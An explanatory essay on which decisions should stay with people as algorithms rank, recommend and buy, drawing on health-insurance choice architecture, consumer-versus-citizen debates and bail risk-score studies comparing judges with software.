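# Which Decisions Should Remain Human When Algorithms Shape People's Choices

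## How do algorithms shape the options people choose between?

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn data into a result. Search engines, shops, news feeds and travel sites use algorithms to rank what people see. AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps for a user, can also make purchases. Banks, employers and courts use related software when they decide on loans, dismissals and prison sentences. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about which of these decisions people should make themselves. The question is difficult partly because software usually takes over one part of a choice at first, and then perhaps another.

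Health insurance is a useful example because the choice is expensive and people find it hard. Americans who buy their own cover can use exchanges, which are online marketplaces run by the federal government or a state. *Choice Architecture for Healthier Insurance Decisions* (Dellaert, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that in 2020 the exchanges offered a 40-year-old with moderate medical needs 38 plans on average, and 95 in one place. The plans differ in their premium (the monthly price), their deductible (what the patient pays before the insurer starts to pay) and the charge for each visit to a doctor. In an October 2026 survey of just over 1,000 Americans, 48% had used an AI tool to review health plans (Casolo, 2026, *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans*). The figure comes from eHealth, an insurance broker that has some stake in the matter because it uses voice AI agents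 for its own customer calls (Vartabedian, 2026, *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*).

### Choice architecture and the option set

Choice architecture is the order, defaults, wording and effort that influence a choice without removing any option. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) explains the idea with an imaginary school cafeteria. Its director discovers that children eat more of a food when it is at eye level, or at the beginning or end of the line rather than in the middle. Moving the fruit can therefore change how much of it they eat, even though the menu stays the same. The director is a "choice architect", as are the official who decides where a candidate's name goes on a ballot and the administrator who sets up a company's health-plan enrolment.

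The option set is the alternatives a person sees when choosing, as opposed to all that exist. A plan on the fourth page of results is still for sale, but a shopper who stops at the first page won't consider it. Consumer Reports (2013), the American consumer organisation, looked at how several exchanges displayed their plans and concluded that shoppers use the first group they see as a baseline for the rest, and won't always know what they aren't seeing.

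Dellaert and colleagues measured how much showing fewer options at first reduces the number people consider. They gave about 1,300 people the same 40 plans and recorded which ones each person inspected. People who saw the whole list at once looked at about 33 plans. When the first page showed only some of the plans, people could see the rest with one click, but they looked at 14 plans if the first page held ten and 8 if it held three.

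A website can't easily avoid all this by presenting the plans neutrally, because it is hard to say what a neutral presentation would be. Alphabetical order favours insurers whose names begin with A. Random order favours whichever plan happens to come first, and makes comparison harder. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue that putting first what people would have picked anyway often fails too, because if the arrangement changes what people pick, they may have had no earlier preference to follow. They point to patients who are far more likely to accept an operation when told that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead.

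In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) thinks the argument that some arrangement of options is unavoidable proves less than its defenders suppose. Koralus points out that large framing effects are hard to find, and that for many choices a wide range of equivalent presentations would give about the same results. Koralus also objects to using the word "architecture" for arrangements that nobody designed, and compares it to calling the Amazon rainforest a garden. Both points seem right, but a website showing forty plans on a small screen still has to put them in some order, and there the order has a measurable effect. Koralus's objection does apply when a seller uses this as an excuse, because the need for some order doesn't justify the particular order the seller picked.

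### From ranking plans to buying one

Software does the least when it only filters and ranks. Even this can move a great many choices, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a site lists ten plans, that attention to a plan falls as one over its rank, and that people buy in proportion to attention. The first plan then has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on down to 1/10:

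1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93

The first plan's share of sales is 1/2.93, or about 34%, and the tenth plan's is 0.1/2.93, or about 3.4%. Moving a plan from the bottom to the top therefore increases its sales tenfold, even though every plan stays on the list at the same price. Under this rule, the ratio of the first plan's sales to the last plan's always equals the number of plans, so in a list of forty, the first would sell forty times as much as the last.

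Real shoppers consider prices as well as positions, so the 34% is not a reliable forecast of their choices. The closest real figures come from sales records that Dellaert and colleagues obtained from a Dutch insurance broker. When the broker ranked plans by price and showed ten to a page, 47.7% of buyers chose the top plan. In 2010 it began to rank plans by price and quality together and to show the top three on their own, and the share rose to 60.7%. Some buyers would have chosen the top plan in a price ranking wherever it appeared, because it was cheap. The plans and the advertising also changed between the two years, and the broker could not show that its customers had ended up better off.

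A short first page can help or hurt shoppers, depending on what the ranking is for. In the experiment with 40 plans, the researchers told people to aim for the lowest total cost for a family with given medical needs. With the plans in random order, people overpaid by an average of $4,305 a year compared with the best plan on the list. With the best plans first, they overpaid by $1,186, and by $745 when the first page held only three plans. A second experiment ordered the plans largely against the shopper's interest, as a site might if it earned more from expensive plans. A short first page then raised the average overpayment from $571 to $912.

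A default goes further, because it decides for anyone who does nothing. Thaler and colleagues point out that some default has to exist, since there must be a rule for people who never answer. A site can require an answer before letting anyone proceed, but they think this suits simple yes-or-no questions better than complicated ones. Choosing insurance is complicated, and many people take no action. According to the *Health Insurance Exchanges 2026 Open Enrollment Report* (2026) from CMS, the US agency that oversees the exchanges, 23.1 million people signed up for 2026. The exchanges automatically re-enrolled 8.8 million of them, or 45% of all returning customers. Most could expect to stay in the same plan or move to another from the same insurer, but if the insurer had no plans left to offer, some exchanges could place a customer with a different company. The Hamilton Project (2016), a policy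 programme at the Brookings Institution, published a proposal to switch people to better plans by default. A regulator with enough data on a person would make the switch whenever the gain was large and unambiguous, and the person could still pick any other plan.

Software can also recommend a single plan. A recommendation carries a goal inside it, which the shopper may or may not share. *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations* describes an experiment on a mock exchange that recommended the plan with the lowest expected yearly cost, and varied whether the advice came from similar consumers, from physicians or from the government. Lowest expected cost is a sensible aim. Someone who would pay more to keep a trusted doctor has a different one. (Cass Sunstein has proposed "choice engines", software that recommends options so as to correct for a chooser's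 missing information or biases, and they raise the same difficulty.)

Next, the software buys the plan once the person approves it. Car insurance has come close to this. In Market Realist's *Can You Actually Buy Car Insurance Through AI?* (2026), a reviewer got real quotes inside ChatGPT through an add-on from Insurify, a comparison site, and picked one. The insurer or Insurify's licensed agency then completed the sale. The reviewer still had several quotes to compare. If the software does the comparing and presents a single plan for approval, the person can only accept that plan or start again.

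At the highest level of automation, the software buys without asking. In *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice*, Gal gives the example of a washing machine from Samsung and IBM that detects when detergent is low and orders more. The owner chooses the algorithm and perhaps some of its settings, and the algorithm makes the later purchases. Software that bought insurance this way would take one instruction ("keep me covered, keep my doctor, spend under $400 a month") and switch plans every autumn. Gal calls it a paradox that giving up the choice is itself a choice. That initial choice makes the arrangement delegation, which means handing a choice to someone or something else while keeping the power to take it back.

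Someone can also buy for a person who never delegated the decision, and this doesn't require an AI agent. In 2025 CMS cancelled the health coverage of about a quarter of a million people who had been enrolled without their authorization. The agency had already changed its systems to stop insurance agents and brokers from changing a customer's enrolment without the customer's involvement.

### Why a screen differs from a shelf

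In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that algorithms have done more than speed up the kind of steering shops have long done by arranging their shelves to sell. She starts from the nudge, Thaler and Sunstein's word for a piece of choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding options or much altering their cost. A speed hump is a simple nudge, and it slows ambulances as well as speeding drivers. Google Maps also steers drivers without compelling them, but a driver who ignores its advice immediately gets new advice based on the car's new position and live traffic. Yeung calls this kind of steering a hypernudge.

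In Yeung's account, software shapes choices by using personal data to continually adjust what people see. It responds to what a person just did, sends the data back to the company, which can reuse it for other purposes, and adjusts each person's screen in light of what the whole population is doing. An insurance site built this way might detect that a visitor lingers over low premiums and move plans with low premiums and large deductibles up the list for that visitor alone. Shoppers in a store see the same shelf, but two visitors to the site may see different options and have no easy way to find out. Software can also affect many more people at once than a physical measure can. A speed hump affects a car or two at a time, while one change at Facebook can reach millions of users.

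Yeung reasons from how the mechanism works and does not measure how much stronger it is than a fixed display. The Dutch broker's figures cannot show the difference, because the broker applied the same ranking formula to every visitor, but they do suggest that a company can steer people's choices considerably without any personal data. Adjustment can also help people. A driver who takes a wrong turn is glad when the route updates, and a ranking that fits one family's medical needs should serve that family better than a ranking for the average household.

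### Deciding for a person and deciding about one

In every case so far the decision belonged to the shopper to begin with, and the software influenced it or made it on the shopper's behalf. This is deciding *for* a person. An insurer's software may also read an application and set the price, refuse cover, or later turn down a claim. Here an institution decides *about* a person, and the applicant never had that decision to hand over. Yeung draws a similar line between systems that guide someone's choice and systems that issue a decision themselves, such as a payday lender's software that approves or rejects a loan. (Data protection law has special rules for a "solely automated decision", one about a person in which no human takes a meaningful part.)

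People can more easily avoid an algorithm that helps them choose than one an institution uses to make decisions about them. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, distinguish the harm an algorithm does to its users, who had at least some say in adopting it, from the harm it does to people who had none. For example, when a police force relies on biased crime data, the police choose the software, but the people they target bear most of the harm. A shopper who dislikes a comparison site can switch to another, whereas an insurance applicant can try another insurer but cannot choose the software that any insurer uses. Both kinds of algorithm can operate on one website at once, with one ranking plans for a visitor while an insurer's system calculates what to charge that visitor for each.

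### Four things that "remaining human" can mean

People who say a decision should remain human may mean any of four powers, and someone can hold one of these without the others.

One power that is easy to lose without noticing is setting the goal, which means deciding what counts as a good plan. Dellaert and colleagues found that US health insurance exchanges most often sort plans by premium, although a plan with a low premium can cost a sick family far more over the year. A shopper who never changes the sort order has accepted the site's goal. Another power is deciding which options appear and being able to bring up more.

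Another power is the final say. Engineers speak of a human "in the loop" when a person must approve a system's output or can override it. Dowding and Taylor use that phrase only for approval, and put the human "on the loop" when the software acts by itself unless someone steps in. The difference matters in practice because, if nobody responds, the software goes ahead unless it needs approval. The last power is the ability to contest the result by learning the reasons, objecting, and having someone reconsider.

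A shopper whose agent offers a single plan to approve has the final say but very little control over the options. A person who tells an agent to keep the same doctor and spend under $400 sets the goal but gives up the final say on each purchase. A rejected insurance applicant has none of these three powers, because the insurer set the goal, chose the possible outcomes and made the decision. For the applicant, a human decision can only mean that a person at the insurer made it or that the applicant can contest it afterwards.

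## How do personal, consumer and political choices differ?

Choosing a health plan is mostly a consumer choice, because the person who picks the plan pays for it and lives with the result. Personal choices, such as whom to marry or what work to do, shape a person's own life. Political choices set the rules for a whole community. Most writing on the subject compares consumers with citizens and leaves out personal choices. A review of Sunstein's *#Republic* in the magazine Comment suggests that he underrates ways of life beyond those two roles. That seems right, since choosing a spouse fits neither role.

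### When wanting something is reason enough

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the political theorist Jon Elster objects to treating votes like purchases. He criticizes social choice theory, which starts with a fixed group of people, a fixed list of options and each person's ranking of them, and looks for a rule that combines these rankings into one for the group. The rule must meet certain conditions. For example, if everybody prefers A to B, the group must too, and no single person may dictate the result. On this view, voters, like shoppers, privately register what they want and leave the system to combine everyone's preferences.

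Consumer sovereignty is the standard by which a system is good if individuals get what they already want. Elster thinks applying it to politics confuses the market with the forum, where citizens argue. He accepts the standard only where the consumer's options "differ only in the way they affect him". Liking red is reason enough to buy a red phone, but liking a law is not reason enough to support it, because the law also binds people who dislike it. Those people can fairly object if the preference behind the law is spiteful, or if its holders copied it from their neighbours.

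Votes are also a less reliable guide than purchases to what people want, because voters can gain by not voting for their first choice. Suppose 45 of 100 voters put A first, 40 put B first, and 15 put C first and B second. If everyone votes for their first choice, A wins with 45 votes. If C's supporters vote for B instead, B wins with 55, a result they prefer. A shopper has no such reason to buy a phone they like less. Elster reports that only two kinds of voting method never give people a reason to vote against their real preferences. One lets a single person dictate the result, and the other draws the winner at random, giving each option a chance equal to its share of first choices.

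Adding up preferences could still handle some conflicts, such as neighbours dumping garbage in each other's backyards. Elster doubts that it could stop people from leaving their garbage to future generations, who have no vote. He also thinks that politics has to create justice, and that adding up people's existing preferences is the wrong way to do this.

The alternative Elster considers comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wants citizens to change their preferences through public debate. Speakers in such a debate can't argue for a policy just because it benefits them. People who have to keep talking about the common good may eventually come to care about it. Elster has much sympathy for this view but raises seven objections. Debate has to end, and people who still disagree must then vote. The people with time to take part are disproportionately privileged. Groups can talk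 themselves into shared mistakes, and Elster would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it. People who profit from a policy also find it easy to believe an economic theory in which that policy is the only way to help everyone. He concludes that argument should be at the core of politics but can only supplement voting.

### Preferences formed by the options on offer

Social choice theory also assumes that people's preferences don't depend on which options are available. Elster's counterexample is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Under the theory, the fox loses nothing if someone then keeps the grapes from it, because it no longer wants them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because they were out of reach, so its preference can't justify withholding them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Being unable to have something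 can also make people want it more.

The journalism scholar Jay Rosen gives a political example in the Boston Review. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's corrupt intelligence chief, bribed and intimidated the big national broadcasters and told them to show game shows, soap operas and sports, with as little politics as possible. Rosen thinks Montesinos wanted to keep Peruvians from developing a taste for politics, so that the state could answer any later demand for political programmes by saying that people preferred entertainment. Rosen gives no audience figures, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is. Sunstein described a milder version in a Benton Foundation text on broadcasting, where he argued that both serious and sensational programmes can give viewers a taste for more of the same.

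It is harder to defend a ranking by pointing to what people click on when they can choose only from the options the software shows them, and the software may have helped form the tastes it now serves. It doesn't follow that somebody else should correct people's tastes. The essay *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* describes a cautious view, which it calls Burkean, that officials can hardly know how their actions shape preferences and would probably not choose well if they did. The same doubt applies to a company that says it knows what its users would want on reflection.

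### One person as consumer and citizen

The philosopher Mark Sagoff, in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), noticed that he wanted different things as a consumer and as a citizen. He saved fifty dollars by fixing a couple of traffic tickets, but later helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He loved his car and hated the bus, yet he voted for candidates who promised to tax gasoline to pay for public transport. In his account, people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to achieve what they think is right for the community.

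Some differences between consumer and political choices have a simpler explanation. One extra passenger can't improve a bus service, so a person may sensibly drive today and vote for a tax that would improve the buses for everyone. But that doesn't explain why Sagoff supported protecting the Colorado squawfish, a fish he had no use for.

Sagoff's main argument is that a belief about what is right differs from a preference, such as a wish for blue ink, because the belief can be mistaken and other people can argue against it. He therefore objects when economists measure beliefs about pollution or safety by asking how much people would pay to have their way, although he is happy to let markets decide how many yo-yos to make. Economists give reasons for their own belief that policy should be efficient, rather than asking one another how much they would pay for it, and Sagoff thinks other people's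 beliefs deserve the same treatment.

Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, shares Sagoff's conclusion but thinks he draws the line between consumers and citizens in the wrong place. Keat argues that people, as a culture, value consumption as well as nature, and that they have to settle conflicts between these shared values as citizens. This seems to improve on Sagoff's account, because a voter who opposes a gasoline tax that would hurt poor commuters is making a citizen's argument, even though it concerns what people can afford to buy.

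In *Republic.com* (2001), Sunstein applied a similar contrast to the internet, worrying about readers who see only what they have chosen to see. The philosopher Thomas Nagel explains in his review, *Information Cocoons* (2001), that Sunstein distinguishes consumer sovereignty from political sovereignty, the standard by which citizens form and justify collective decisions through public reasons. Consumer sovereignty is enough to justify a ban on censorship, because censorship stops people from saying and hearing what they want. But it doesn't explain why American law keeps streets and parks open to speakers whom passers-by would rather avoid. Explaining that requires the idea that citizens should sometimes hear things they didn't ask to hear.

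Nagel thinks it is tendentious to call the individual's side of this "consumer" sovereignty. He has a point, because people who want to read and say what they like are not necessarily acting as consumers. The philosopher Andrew Cohen (2002), in *Book Reviews*, goes further and objects that political sovereignty pulls everything into politics. In his view, free individuals should decide for themselves what counts as a wide enough range of opinions. The objection is not decisive, because Sunstein does not want political sovereignty to govern every choice. His *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), an article adapted from the book, calls consumer sovereignty a worthy ideal for many purposes.

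### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions about any choice: who bears the result, whether the chooser owes other people reasons, whether the chooser can undo the choice, and whether making it also shapes the chooser's preferences. The table applies them to choosing a spouse, buying a phone and voting.

| Test | Choosing a spouse | Choosing a phone | Casting a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
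| Who bears the result? | The couple and any children | Mostly the buyer | Everyone under the government |
| Does the chooser owe reasons? | To the partner, but not to the public | To nobody | To fellow citizens |
| Can the chooser undo it? | Partly, and at great cost | Usually, for some money | Not alone, and not before the next election |
| Does choosing form preferences? | Deeply | A little | Often, through argument and campaigns |

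Choosing a spouse also differs from choosing a purchase because the other person has to choose too. Software that ranks phones by value for money has no equivalent measure for ranking partners. Keat points out that someone who refuses to put a price on a friendship is saying that its value can't be measured against the value of things they could buy. People who marry also form many of their later wishes together, which is partly why philosophers count marriage among the hard choices.

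The entry on reasons for voting is consistent with the secret ballot, which most democracies use. Secrecy protects voters from pressure when they vote, and nobody can make them explain their choice. But other citizens can still expect reasons in the debate beforehand and from the politicians who win.

Each test identifies a different way that delegating a choice to software can go wrong. When people bear the results of their own choices, a mistake by the software falls on the person who decided to rely on it, and if they can undo the choice, they can correct the mistake. When people owe others reasons for a choice, accuracy isn't enough, because even a perfect prediction of what someone wants doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept it. When people form their preferences by choosing, there may be no settled preference to predict, and the software's suggestion may create one. Buying a phone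 raises little difficulty on any of these tests, so the buyer loses little by leaving the choice to software, while voting raises difficulties on all of them.

### A news feed, an energy tariff and a boycott

Many choices fit more than one column of the table. Someone who reads about football instead of the budget doesn't have to justify that choice to anyone, and can read about the budget tomorrow. In that respect a news feed is a consumer product. But readers also vote, so other people may be harmed too if the feed leaves them ignorant. Sunstein also feared group polarization, in which people who talk mostly to those who agree with them adopt more extreme versions of the views they already held. This happens because they hear many arguments for their own side and few against it, and because they want the others to think well of them.

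The law professor Dan Hunter (2002), in *Philippic.com*, rejected nearly all of this. He called perfect filtering practically science fiction, and thought that even if it arrived, it would differ little from the filtering newspapers and broadcasters already did. The sociologist Michael Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, a reply to Sunstein, thought the worry exaggerated because people also share experiences in everyday life. How far feeds change opinions is a question for experiments. But one of Sunstein's examples in 2001 was Zatso.com, where users picked the topics for a personal newscast, whereas on a feed that adjusts to clicks, the company's software picks. A defender of consumer sovereignty therefore can't simply say that readers chose what they see. An individual reader's choice can stay a private matter, but the rule that ranks news for millions of people affects all of them as citizens,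 and they can reasonably ask for the reasons behind it.

A home energy tariff is closer to the phone, because the household pays the bill and can usually switch when the contract ends. Suppose tariff A costs $1,000 a year and tariff B costs $1,060, but A uses dirtier power that does $100 more harm to other people. Software told to find the cheapest tariff picks A. The household saves $60 and other people lose $100, a net loss of $40. If the government adds a $100 charge to A, A costs $1,100 and the same software, given the same instruction, picks B.

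The household can then leave the choice to software without harming anyone else, but only because officials have already made a political decision. They had to estimate the harm, decide how much to count people not yet born, and decide whether to help poor households with their bills. A charge also can't cover some objections to dirty power. Keat uses a polluted river to explain why. If a factory downstream has to clean the water, the polluter could pay the cost. But someone who thinks polluting the river is simply wrong is making a moral claim, and the right response is to argue about whether it is true.

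In a boycott, people use purchases for a political purpose. Someone who stops buying grapes to support farm workers is acting mainly for other people, and usually wants to tell others why. An AI agent told only to buy the cheapest fruit would break the boycott without the owner noticing, but the shopping is easy to delegate if the owner tells the agent not to buy grapes. Deciding that the workers' cause is just and persuading neighbours to join are still the owner's tasks as a citizen.

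### Do consumers and voters really behave differently?

Schudson (2007), in *Citizens, Consumers, and the Good Society*, uses boycotts to argue against the contrast between selfish consumers and public-spirited citizens. From 1765, American colonists refused to buy British goods and signed public lists, which drew ordinary men and women with no interest in political theory into politics. Much everyday shopping isn't selfish either, because people buy a lot for others. Politics, on the other hand, is often self-serving. Candidates promise lower taxes, and Schudson points out that the White Citizens' Councils, like the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, were volunteer groups of active citizens. He adds that liberals who dislike consumer culture often urge working people to vote for their own economic interests, which amounts to asking them to vote as consumers.

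In *Citizen or Consumer?*, from a 2015 debate, the political economist Michael Munger argues that voters behave worse than shoppers. A person choosing a phone can easily find reliable information about it, and then gets the phone they chose. A voter has poor information about the candidates and almost no chance of changing the result, so they have little reason to learn more. Voters therefore tend to choose whatever makes them feel good, which is how critics say consumers behave. Munger thinks consumers behave better than that, since many recycle and pay extra for fair-trade goods.

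Both replies succeed against any version of the distinction that rests on motives. They are much weaker against Elster's version, which depends on whom a choice affects. Munger relies on the same point when he says that ill-informed shoppers harm only themselves while ill-informed voters harm everyone else. He concludes that governments should do less. One could equally conclude that voters need better information, and voting still differs from buying under either conclusion.

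Schudson also keeps part of the distinction between consumer and political choices. In ordinary shopping, he says, people think about a small circle, whereas in politics they should think about everyone in the political community. Politics is also more likely to raise the question of how to divide resources fairly. A shopper may feel guilty about having too much, but the purchase doesn't require a group to agree on who should have what. Boycotts don't fully remove this difference, because shoppers influence a market in proportion to what they spend. A rich person's boycott therefore has more effect than a poor person's, while each has one vote. If people tried to settle questions of fairness through purchases alone, the richest would have the most influence over the outcome.

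### Why decisions about a person need separate treatment

The choices discussed so far are ones people make for themselves or take part in making together. When a bank decides on a loan or a court on a sentence, one party decides and another bears most of the result. The applicant's preferences can't settle whether to grant a loan, because nearly every applicant wants one, and the institution's preferences can't settle it either. Keat discusses Sagoff's example of a court that decided whether a defendant was guilty by asking the jurors, before they had heard any evidence, which verdict they would prefer, and adding up the benefits of each. Keat thinks this looks absurd because there are established rules about which evidence counts, and the jurors' preferences aren't evidence.

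Sagoff describes people who asked for reasons and didn't get them. Radioactive waste from the wartime atomic bomb project was buried near Lewiston, a town in New York State, and parents there had learned of leukaemia cases among local children. At a meeting, they demanded to know the truth about the danger and why they should have to bear it. An official from a chemical company replied that corporations were people, and that people could talk to people about their feelings and needs. Sagoff compares the residents to Joseph K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns what he is accused of. A bank makes the same mistake as the official when a rejected applicant wants to know why they were rejected and whether the reason was a good one, and it sends a friendly message and a list of other products.

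Consent also works differently, because the loan decision was never the applicant's to delegate. Even if people should be free to delegate their own choices, it doesn't follow that a bank may delegate its decisions about them.

Democratic approval of the rules is not enough either. A legislature that sets lending rules owes the public its reasons, and citizens who dislike the rules can vote for someone else. But a rejected applicant may accept the rules and still think the bank got the facts wrong. That applicant needs an answer from whoever decided the case, no matter how many voters approve of the rules.

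## How do human and machine decisions differ, and does human review help?

A rejected applicant wants an answer from whoever decided the case, and that may be an employee who approved a program's result. Whether the employee improved the decision is a factual question. Researchers have studied it most closely in American bail hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial, must first deposit money (cash bail), or stays in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Bail suits this research because the court later learns whether the people it released came back, whereas no later event shows whether a prison sentence was fair.

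### Who predicts better?

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison. The researchers trained a program on past cases to predict which defendants would miss court or commit a crime if released, then estimated what would have happened if the program had chosen whom to release. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but the researchers could solve much of this problem because the courts had assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Many of the people a strict judge jailed resembled people a lenient judge released, so the researchers could use the lenient judge's records to estimate what those jailed defendants would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tested a range of assumptions.

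In these simulations, the program could cut crime, which mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, explains that the judges erred by releasing people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants arrested for something minor.

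Other comparisons from the same period were less favorable to software. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a study by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the participants did so well partly because the researchers told them after each guess whether it was right. People did considerably worse in studies without this feedback.

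The scores that courts use are also fairly weak predictors. Given one defendant who later got into trouble and one who didn't, six bail tools scored the first higher between 64% and 73% of the time, according to a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. Guessing would get the order right half the time.

More recent evidence comes from randomized trials. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of them, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which calculates scores from nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record. The researchers estimated that the PSA alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it than the judge did, without clearly catching more of those who would cause trouble. The same was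 true of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, when it was asked to decide from the same facts. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the models available in December 2026, so this result is a poor guide to how current models would do.

In Wisconsin the PSA was harsher than the judge, but a newer trial in Utah found the opposite. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges decided from written files, with or without the PSA. When the PSA favoured release without bail, judges who hadn't seen its recommendation demanded cash in about 80% of cases. The PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere, although each place has its own rules for turning them into recommendations. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether machines in general are harsher than people.

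### Which mistakes matter more

A court can jail someone who would have behaved well, or release someone who goes on to commit a crime. A rule that reduces one of these mistakes usually increases the other, so whether one decision-maker is better depends partly on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge clearly does better than the PSA if requiring cash bail needlessly is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release that leads to a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as one that leads to a violent crime. Below those figures, they couldn't tell from the data which was better, and the PSA wasn't clearly better at any weighting they tried.

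Imai and colleagues add that a risk score only predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail. Bail might stop one defendant from committing a crime, make no difference to another with the same score, and make a third more likely to offend. When the researchers assumed that bail itself does a lot of harm, judges who saw the PSA tended to make better decisions than judges who didn't, because they demanded cash less often. With other assumptions, the result was often unclear. Arrest records alone can't establish how much harm bail does, because that also depends on how much a few weeks of someone's freedom is worth. People have to make that judgment before software can apply it.

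### Consistency and unusual facts

A fixed formula gives the same score whenever it gets the same facts. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and Ben-Michael and colleagues had to choose a setting that prevented this. People are much less consistent than a formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though the courts had assigned the cases at random. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program to imitate judges' decisions, and it reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it kept their usual habits but left out their day-to-day variation.

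Consistency is only good if the formula is good, and a formula can't account for a fact that nobody recorded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference between a program and a judge in symbols. A program predicts f(X), where X is the recorded facts, such as age and past arrests. A judge predicts g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant facts missing from the program's data, such as real remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner. U gives the judge an advantage over the program and ε a disadvantage, but the judge takes in both at once and can easily mistake a defendant's nervousness for a useful clue.

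*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well in the past because doctors had given them much better care than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rating would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The pattern in the data was real, but it took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma to see why following it would be dangerous.

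### Reasons and responsibility

Whether a program's decisions can be explained depends on the program, though people often assume that only human decisions can be. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a tool in a large American city. The tool adds up points for facts such as earlier convictions, so anyone with the scoring sheet can see what raised a defendant's score. By contrast, the company behind COMPAS publishes little about how that tool works.

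Judges can give reasons, but these may not describe how they really decided. Judges claim to weigh many factors when they set bail, but in one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule that used only two factors best explained the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that algorithms are often easier than people to explain and correct. Caputo also draws on the law on government agencies, under which a court can check that an agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, even if the court knows too little to say whether the decision was right.

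A defendant can see from a points sheet that two missed court dates added to the score, but still can't see why they should count when the defendant was in hospital both times. A judge can listen to the defendant's objection and change the decision. A language model can also reply to it, but the reply may not describe what produced the original answer.

A program can't lose its job or answer to a higher court, so the responsibility for its mistakes has to fall on people. Advice from a program can change how that responsibility feels. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases where bail judges received a recommendation with cases where they didn't. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this fits the idea that a recommendation changes what a decision costs the judge. For example, a judge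 who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the tool advised it. That's helpful if fear of blame had been making judges too harsh, but it also makes it less clear who should answer for the release. (Whether it matters morally that a human decides, apart from results and blame, is a separate question about dignity.)

### When many institutions use one model

A mistake by one loan officer affects that officer's customers. A mistake in a model that many banks use can follow an applicant from bank to bank. Suppose that five banks each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is

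0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same data, the chance is 1 in 10. Each bank has the same error rate in both situations, so a regulator who inspected the banks one at a time would notice no difference. For the applicant the difference is enormous, because applying somewhere else usually works in one situation and never works in the other.

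Real cases fall between these extremes. Banks that share a model may feed it different data or set different cut-offs. People's mistakes are often related too, as when judges all give too much weight to the current charge. The bail studies can't show how much a shared model adds to the problem, because they examine tools within particular court systems and don't follow one person through several institutions.

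One advantage of a shared model is that its maker can correct a mistake for all five banks at once, which is much quicker than retraining five loan departments. But the mistake is harder to find when every bank gives the same answer. If one bank had lent to the rejected applicants and they had repaid their loans, the others would have had evidence that they were wrong.

### What judges do with advice

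Most institutions that use software to help make serious decisions have a person review its output, hoping to catch its mistakes. Angelova and colleagues tested whether this works using 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges. The judges overrode the software in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them.

An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge may want fewer people in jail than the tool's designers did. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference shows whether the judge or the tool was better at choosing whom to release.

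Judges' overrides of the tool raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better choosing at random. The other 10% did better than the tool. They had about as much experience as the rest but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

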